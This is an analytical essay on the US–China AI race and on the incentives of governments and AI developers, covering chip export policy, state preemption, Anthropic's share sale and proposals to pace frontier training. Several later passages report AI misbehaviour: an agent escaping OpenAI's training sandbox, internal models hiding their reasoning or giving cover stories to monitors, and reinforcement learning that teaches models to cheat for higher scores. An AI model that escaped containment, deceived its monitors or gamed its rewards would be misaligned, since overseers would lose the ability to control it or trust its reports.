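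All these sources are more reliable about what people knew, and when, than about why they acted. A dated message can show that an executive had read a warning before a launch, which makes it unlikely that they acted in ignorance of it. Statements can also suggest which arena to examine, if the analyst then tests the idea on later decisions. A stated reason is more credible if someone gave it to audiences that wanted to hear different things, or gave it before the decision and then acted on it to their own disadvantage. The best document would be a memo, written before the move, that compared the expected gain in votes or funding with the expected harm in the race, though few people would want to write one.

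## Evidence on governments

American policy allows the sale of advanced chips to a rival, the move that models of the AI race have most trouble explaining. On December 8, 2025, Donald Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for training and running AI models. The government would take a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. Trump dismisses the dangers of the technology itself, but he later said that "whoever wins AI wins", so giving China more computing power looks damaging even by his own reasoning.

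### What Washington allowed

The United States first restricted these exports in 2022, and until January 2026 officials presumed they would refuse a license. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

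Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of that product's shipments to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips.

The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A seller can therefore apply to ship H200s to a customer in Shanghai on better terms than to that customer's subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau confirmed in May that such subsidiaries still need licenses, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

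### Would sales keep China dependent?

The official reason for the sales was national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks has argued more specifically that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push China into making its own, Transformer reports.

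This is a single-arena explanation, but the race differs from the one in most models. Under President Biden, many officials thought that the first country to reach AGI might dominate permanently, so they tried to cut off China's supply of chips. Several of Trump's officials reject that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the belief that AGI is close, saying that it had done harm and that events had all but disproved it. If AGI is not imminent, a rival's extra computing power does less harm, and it matters more whose hardware the world uses. The two administrations could therefore adopt opposite chip policies while both sincerely trying to win.

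If the dependence argument is right, China should buy the chips and put less effort into its own. It hasn't done so. When the Bureau announced the rule on January 13, 2026, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that Sacks himself was saying China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

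Sacks's complaint suggests that he meant the argument seriously. But if the government wanted only to make China dependent, it had a good reason to reconsider in January, and it issued the rule anyway. I would not put much weight on that, though, because an unused permission has little downside.

In the earlier RAND example, the selling government lost 0.4 units in the race from a chip sale. If Beijing lets in only a tenth of the chips, the loss falls to roughly 0.04, and a very small benefit elsewhere would offset it.

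The terms of sale are harder to reconcile with the dependence argument. A seller that wants to make customers dependent on its product usually makes it cheap and plentiful, but Washington limited the quantity and added a 25 percent charge. The wish to protect American supply can explain the limit but not the charge, which gives Chinese buyers one more reason to try Huawei.

### What the sales could bring in elsewhere

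The charge is a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected about $600 million. The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, so four such quarters would add only about 0.05 percent to its revenue. Revenue alone is a poor reason to help a rival, and Trump may have valued the charge more as proof that he had struck a good deal.

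Relations with chipmakers are a more plausible linked arena. AsiaOne reports that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but so did Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and the fund raised a record $239 million. Anthropic lobbied on the other side, for tighter controls. The linked payoff is the value of Nvidia's goodwill to Trump, rather than Nvidia's sales, and nobody has measured that value.

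Trade is also relevant. Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025. At a hearing in January 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. The two governments have since extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027, and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

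A truce could help Trump with voters. When he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said he would ask China to "do more for our farmers". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's losses in agricultural states. But for this to explain the chip sales, the sales must have helped the truce, the truce must help farm exports, and farm exports must win votes. If each step has a 70 percent chance of being true, all three together have a 34 percent chance.

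The truce may also matter to the race itself. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the electronics industry uses all three. If the administration sold chips partly to keep those metals coming, it was protecting its own technology supply, so counting the truce purely as a gain outside the race would overstate the case for nested games.

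Members of Congress watch the same race as the president but don't have to negotiate with Xi, and many of them, in both parties, want tighter controls. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of a bill on tracking chips that giving China "any advantage in this whatsoever is nonsensical". Disagreement over chips therefore seems to follow responsibility for the trade talks at least as much as party, which is what the nested-games explanation predicts. The comparison is imperfect because legislators have their own arena, in which they can please voters by being tough on China while someone else deals with the retaliation.

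### The stricter rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that the rule took effect at once, on the day Trump left for his meeting with Xi.

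The timing of the rule is odd if Trump was simply trading chips for good relations. The truce had less than two months to run, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade explanation could still hold if the rule gave Trump something to bargain with, but it would then fit both tightening and loosening, so it couldn't predict either.

The domestic arena had changed more than the trade talks had. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Democrats had just won the midterm elections and were signaling they would push for tighter controls. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the move could help the department answer its critics.

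However, the Megaspeed affair also gave officials evidence that chips were leaking to China, which is a reason to tighten controls even for someone who cares only about the race. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had already introduced a bill in 2025 to close the same loophole, and the House had passed it, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than whether it was issued.

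It is also unclear who in the administration was behind the policy. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the new restrictions, and that officials in Beijing blamed the restrictions on divisions inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent played down these differences after the summit and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. As with Sentinel, the policy may be a compromise that no single official would have designed.

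The two policies can be consistent, since a Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy H200s. But few Chinese companies are buying them. On November 20 Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license and described "a paucity of orders". Nvidia had already stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without explaining why or for how long.

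Linked arenas explain the original permission best, though not by a wide margin. Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying explain its timing and the 25 percent charge, and the dependence argument explains neither. But at least one senior adviser seems to have believed that argument, and he was wrong about how China would respond. Trump may have been trading chips for other things while some of his officials misjudged the race. The November restrictions can be explained without a linked arena, although one may have hastened them.

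### A reason for almost anything

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a co-author have studied how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. A May 2026 Transformer article, based in large part on their research, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

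Other companies used the argument against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

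None of this shows that the companies were insincere, and the article allows that some advocates of the race are true believers. But a company that cites China in support of every request gives an outsider no way to tell which requests the race really explains. (Transformer has an interest to declare here, as it does. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported research groups that helped to shape Biden's chip controls.)

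Politicians also cite the AI race in support of different policies. Roll Call describes Republicans citing it in favor of lighter regulation, faster permits and waivers of environmental rules for mineral refineries, while Democrats cite it against chip sales. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, a coal state, cited it in favor of more coal. One could have predicted his position from his state's economy alone, though he may be right about what the race requires, since data centers need electricity. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that members "just keep saying it" without having a strategy.

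Few votes seem to depend on winning the AI race. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as critical. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 80 percent said they were concerned about AI, and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities. The pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that voters partly blame data centers for rising energy prices. He thought talk of a race might make data centers more acceptable to Republicans, but noted that voters had mostly rejected a similar tradeoff in the war with Iran, where they were asked to accept higher prices for security.

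Speeding up AI may therefore lose a politician votes. Any positive linked payoff more likely comes from companies and donors than from the general public. This matters for testing the nested-games explanation, because domestic politics could push a president in either direction.

The same difficulty affects an executive order on AI safety that Trump postponed in May 2026, reportedly because of competition with China. A president who wanted to please AI companies would have given the same reason. One way to judge that reason is to compare how long the order would have delayed American developers with the size of their lead. That month, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cited a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. A two-week delay would have used up about 6 percent of that lead,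 but a six-month delay would have used up three quarters of it, making fear of China a much better explanation.

Bessent used the same lead to justify talks when he told CNBC in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. The two positions are compatible, since a country might negotiate from strength abroad while avoiding rules at home that could weaken it. But they show that officials could treat the lead as a reason for caution when they wanted to.

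### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The moratorium did not become law, but the administration and the leading companies kept asking for a single federal standard to replace conflicting state laws.

The dispute over federal override of state AI laws is a contest over rules, which Tsebelis would call institutional design. A developer facing a strict state law can comply or leave the state. Federal override adds the option of operating everywhere without complying.

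The race does give a reason for a single standard. Suppose each different state law delays a new model by a week. Ten different laws would delay it by ten weeks, while ten identical laws would delay it by only one, because the same work satisfies them all. On these assumptions, nine of the ten weeks come from differences between the laws.

The companies' later behavior fits this reasoning quite well. As state laws on advanced AI grew more alike, leading developers became friendlier to them, while the rivalry with China stayed much the same. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, similar to laws in California and New York. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that if enough big states agreed, they would "de facto create a national standard".

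This counts against the broader claim that regulation itself would let China win. If OpenAI believed that any safety law was too dangerous in a race, it should have opposed the Illinois bill too. But the episode does not show that the companies had hidden motives, because developers who cared only about speed would also prefer matching laws to conflicting ones. Axios adds that the companies knew how hard a national standard would be to pass.

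In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that giving up regulation would not even help a country win the race. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by cutting safeguards would soon disappear. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. In his view, deregulation survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

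Abiri's explanation combines a nested game with a mistake. Companies that gain from weak rules may be choosing well for themselves, but he argues that politicians who sincerely think weak rules make the country safer are wrong. His figures are not enough to establish this, because a 2 percent gap on a test can still represent months of work. The Commerce Department also later estimated the American lead at eight months, which suggests that it had not vanished.

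The moratorium and the single standard are also different kinds of institution in Tsebelis's scheme. A moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones would be redistributive, since developers would benefit at the expense of people who wanted protection. A federal standard could be efficient, or consolidating if only the largest developers could afford to meet it. Supporters of each version can cite the race, so the best evidence of what they want is the federal rule they would accept. That evidence favors a fight over rules as the explanation for the moratorium, but the race is enough to explain support for a single standard with real safety requirements.

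### Before and after the midterms

In September 2026 Trump dismissed AI's dangers, but by early November he was talking about managing them and was somewhat open to guardrails. His party lost the midterm elections on November 3. Over the next three weeks his administration restricted remote access to chips, and he agreed with Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

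If the election freed Trump to be more careful about AI, pressure from donors explains this better than pressure from voters. Four fifths of the public were already concerned about the danger, which gave him a reason to sound cautious before the election and less reason afterward. Companies that opposed regulation were most useful to his party during the campaign, so he would have had more freedom once it was over.

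The dates support even that version only weakly. Trump's tone changed around election day, not clearly after it. He had already agreed with Xi in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and Bessent had announced plans for a safety protocol in May. The November agreement on military decisions continued a negotiation that was well under way before the election.

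Too much else happened at the same time. Huang resigned, Trump met Xi for the third time in a year, and AI systems continued to improve. Politics also still mattered after November 3, because a more hostile Congress was due to take office in January. This gave a White House expecting hearings on chip exports a new reason to look strict.

Even without these complications, one election is very little evidence. If Trump's public line on AI shifts about once every two months for reasons unrelated to elections, the chance of at least one shift in the month after any given date is about 39 percent. If half of all shifts are toward caution, the chance of a cautious one is still about 22 percent.

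The Senate would provide a better test than the presidency, which offers only one case at a time. About a third of senators face the voters in any one election, but all of them watch the same AI race. A researcher could compare the AI votes of senators who were running in 2026 with those of senators who were not, both before and after the November election. If those who were running changed their positions more, the election would be a likely reason.

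### China's arenas

China's refusal of most H200s also looks like a bad move if one considers only the AI race, since its companies face growing demand for computing power. The refusal slows China's AI development, so it isn't a reckless move in the race, but the same competing explanations apply. Beijing may be preparing for a long race, or protecting chipmakers with influence in the government. Or it may have overestimated how quickly those chipmakers can catch up, as Bessent implied when he said that they were "probably many years behind".

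The companies and the state want different things here. Internet firms bought what they could, while officials held up the rest. A model that treats China as a single player would leave this out, and an American official who took the refusal as proof that nobody in China was in a hurry would miss it too. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But the government's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for the technology, doesn't mention AGI, and in the five-year plan published in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

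Actions show a government's plans better than documents do. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state racing to AGI would probably need to do. This is decent evidence against a Chinese crash program, although the government could start one later or hide its early stages.

The motives of ministries and local governments are harder to observe. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, as one would expect of an economic planner. Security agencies may think differently. City leaders who subsidize an AI company may want jobs, or they may want to impress their superiors in Beijing. If promotion depended on attracting such companies, officials in many cities could speed up AI development without any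 of them caring about the United States. A researcher testing this would need to know which officials were promoted and why, but the party does not explain its promotions.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that humans could lose control of AI. The warning went further than Xi's Shanghai speech. If the essay reflects what he and his colleagues believe, then China's push for speed is closer to reckless by its leaders' own estimates. But the essay may be meant to prepare officials for new rules, support China's proposals for global governance, or let one group in a debate test its position. It does not show how likely the leadership thinks disaster is, or what they would give up to avoid it.

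American statements can affect debates in China about AI safety. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just after the United States released its AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American officials may have written that line partly for an audience at home.

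Outsiders can reconstruct much of American policy from hearings, donations, earnings calls and complaints from angry officials. China has fewer open contests over policy, and its officials have more to lose by describing them. An analyst therefore learns much less from finding no evidence of a linked arena in Beijing than from finding none in Washington. The lack of evidence also makes it easy to fall back on a single-arena explanation for China while attributing a full set of domestic motives to American leaders. Chinese analysts have the opposite problem with Washington, where so many motives are visible that they can find one for almost any decision.

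## Evidence on AI developers

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no vote. Altman returned as chief executive the following week.

Employees and investors had forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many were loyal to Altman but also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt without him. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

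The directors themselves seem to have overlooked an arena, a mistake Tsebelis usually attributes to the observer. They had the votes but did not foresee that staff and Microsoft could leave them with an empty company.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. It would therefore be wrong to count the crisis as a case of the company putting profit before caution. Still, anyone who relies on a board to slow an AI company down has to consider how staff and investors could respond.

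### What Anthropic's shareholders can do

Anthropic has tried to protect its leaders from stock market pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. On matters that go to shareholders generally, a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes, so it can outvote all other shares combined.

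In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the document less favorably. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body.

Either way, public shareholders cannot remove Dario Amodei, which gives him some of the freedom that party discipline gave the Finnish Communists. Their votes give the stock market little influence over Anthropic's decisions, but money may give it more. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. If revenue kept growing at that rate, Anthropic would take in another $800 billion in eight quarters, but if growth slowed to 10 percent a quarter, that would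 take 18 quarters.

Those commitments make slow growth more dangerous for Anthropic than you would guess from its bank balance. But some of the revenue is the prize of the race itself. That revenue belongs in the linked payoff only to the extent that debts or the share price make it worth more to the company.

Investors seem to have affected how Anthropic talks. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better models without human guidance. The two positions are compatible if people stay in charge of the loop, but Anthropic emphasized the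 opportunity when addressing investors and the need for a limit when addressing lawmakers.

The share sale's effect on what Anthropic built is harder to find. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, two weeks after it filed and shortly before its shares began trading. The timing fits a company trying to impress investors, but Anthropic also had a reason to respond to Google, whether or not it was selling shares, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on October 28.

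Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a decision that investors had less reason to like. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The company did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that gap.

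The delay is the best evidence against a simple investor explanation. It would be stronger evidence if investors knew about the delay when they bought their shares, because a delay unknown outside the company cannot hurt the share price.

### Developers with different outside pressures

If money from outside drives recklessness, developers that need it less should be more careful, provided that they are about equally advanced.

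| Developer | Outside reasons to hurry | Conduct in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A share sale and large computing commitments | Launched a stronger model during the sale, but delayed pretraining the next one |
| OpenAI | Investors and a very large consumer business | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September |
| Google | Relatively few, since advertising can pay for its AI work | Launched four Gemini models in seven weeks |
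| xAI | A founder's public promises, though its parent SpaceX has other income | Trailed the leaders and promised to overtake within months |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Cloud customers, recruits and outside programmers | Gave away models that they cannot recall |

Google had the least need to impress new investors, yet it launched models faster than any other developer, according to Artificial Analysis. It was also near the top of the rankings all autumn, so desperation to catch up doesn't explain its pace well. But the number of launches may be a misleading measure of recklessness, since four modest updates could be safer than one large advance.

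xAI and the Chinese companies don't help much, because their place in the race explains their conduct about as well as their outside interests do. Elon Musk admitted in November that his next model, Grok 4.8, was not as good as one of Anthropic's. Chinese developers are also behind, and short of chips. Their practice of releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, brings them users and recruits, but it would also be a sensible way to compete for a company that can't win on capability.

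Anthropic and OpenAI make the fairest comparison, and both slowed down. OpenAI paused after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic, by contrast, said it was acting in advance. This difference doesn't obviously follow from who was paying the two companies.

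Staff are another arena, and since 2023 some have pushed for caution instead. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps a developer recruit better engineers, which makes the linked payoff from recklessness smaller or even negative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. That would make the signal less reliable, but rivals might still respond to it.

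If Anthropic's warnings were an attempt to please the American government, they failed. The company has had trouble with the government as a customer and more trouble with it as a regulator. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw the leaders of AI companies as a growing political liability.

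### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place before training or releasing more capable models. The company dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors continued. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

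OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These are single-arena reasons, and in Anthropic's case they hold up fairly well. The company had just raised $30 billion, so it did not need to weaken the policy to close that deal. It also refused the Pentagon's terms the same week, which it presumably would not have done if it were willing to abandon any principle for a customer. However, its leaders could already foresee needing more money later.

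The narrower promise resembles one result in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a comfortable leader pauses and a laggard races. But it is unclear whether Anthropic met its own condition in the autumn. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning, with two profitable quarters and a pitch to investors about a $30 trillion market. Mowshowitz thought its models had recently compared poorly with OpenAI's, but Anthropic still delayed its next model.

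By late 2026 the companies were adding restrictions. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models.

Anthropic's commitments weakened in February and grew somewhat stronger in the autumn. If investors were the main influence, the commitments would probably have weakened as the share sale approached. Amodei attributed the autumn change to AI advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In the terms of the RAND model, he had raised his estimate of *c*, the shared harm, which makes restraint more attractive even if nothing changes in a linked arena.

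### Models that staff want to keep inside

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24, 2026), Mills reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or given cover stories to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.

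Employees were debating whether to keep such models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. These two kinds of restraint have very different downsides.

A company that keeps a model to itself gives up little in the race for capability. Its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals learn less about it. The company does risk losing money from customers and investors. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.2 billion in the third quarter. If withholding a model had prevented all of that growth, the lost revenue for the quarter would have equaled about 4 percent of the company's cash.

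Investors could punish it more heavily because they pay for expected growth. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent on the news that growth had slowed, even though traders had largely expected it. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $40 billion. More of OpenAI's loss would come from ordinary users, who can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Staff own shares, so they would lose money too, although those most worried about the models might gladly accept that.

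A company that stopped training would also lose its place in the race. We can therefore infer something about executives' motives from which option they choose. Executives who cared mainly about sales would release the models, those who cared mainly about capability would keep the models and continue training, and those who thought the danger outweighed everything else would stop training.

In November both companies were mostly keeping their strongest models unreleased and continuing to train, which suggests that the race influences them more than their customers do. This evidence is tentative because developers always have some models they haven't finished testing. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. They know the executives better than outsiders do, but they were predicting a choice that nobody had made yet.

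Keeping a model internal may do little for safety. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. A model that helps to build its successor attracts much less attention than a withheld product, which customers and the public would notice.

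Outsiders can check very little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. That reason is legitimate for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it would also suit a company that wants to keep its lead.

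### Racing while asking for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signing required little sacrifice, since they were asking the government to act and not offering to stop work themselves. But the letter showed the companies that many of the employees they depend on wanted a slower race.

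Amodei began using the phrase in September, and on November 30 he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits and place evaluators inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the government could block training or releases.

Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which is at most a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way if it did not trust its rivals, but so would a company that wanted credit for a rule without giving up much.

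On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they see AI through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". This is close to admitting that they play in several arenas, though they present commercial competition as spreading power and driving progress.

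They suggest using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum. Nobody could train a model below it until the industry had shown that people could still monitor such models.

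To make the idea credible, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepting that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic published its own figures on December 4, and Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was responding in kind and was eager to collaborate. This kind of exchange could build trust in a stag hunt, because each side gave up something small and could see whether the other did the same.

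Kaplan also identified a serious problem with using perplexity as the measure. It is measured after pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the people who spoke to Mills blamed for teaching models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. A badly chosen limit could therefore fail to slow the race and make the models harder to control.

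The companies might settle such details among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

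The suit also raises a fair economic concern, since firms that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money at their customers' expense, much as firms that meet in several markets can keep prices high together. A law would make an agreement safer for the companies and, if Congress wrote it well, harder for them to turn into a cartel.

### Three ways to read the proposals

In Tsebelis's terms, the developers are attempting institutional design. Each can now either race or stop alone, and they are asking for a third option, in which everyone slows down and someone verifies that they do. Whether the result would be efficient or would consolidate the leaders' position depends on the developers' actual goals.

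| Reading | What the companies want | What they should do if a strict bill is about to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere attempt to escape a dilemma | Limits that bind everyone, including themselves | Support it even where it hurts them |
| Regulatory capture | Costs that smaller rivals cannot afford | Support the costs and resist limits on the leaders |
| Reputation at little cost | Credit for having asked | Find fault with the bill or go quiet |

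Trump's adviser David Sacks favors the second reading. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling Amodei's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would equal 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, and twice the revenue of a startup that earned $10 million.

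But Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers, and most startups aren't training frontier models. Some safety advocates might want Congress to extend the rules to smaller models, because people can download and customize them with few safeguards. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress did that.

Some of Amodei's other positions are also odd for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing broad federal override of state laws and saying that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Large firms that design rules for their own benefit usually want both the override and the shield. The proposed waiting period could also hurt the leading company most. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company three months ahead would wait up to 90 days while its nearest rival caught up.

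In September, Sacks had made a broader accusation, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if true, this could not explain why employees of several competing companies had signed the July letter.

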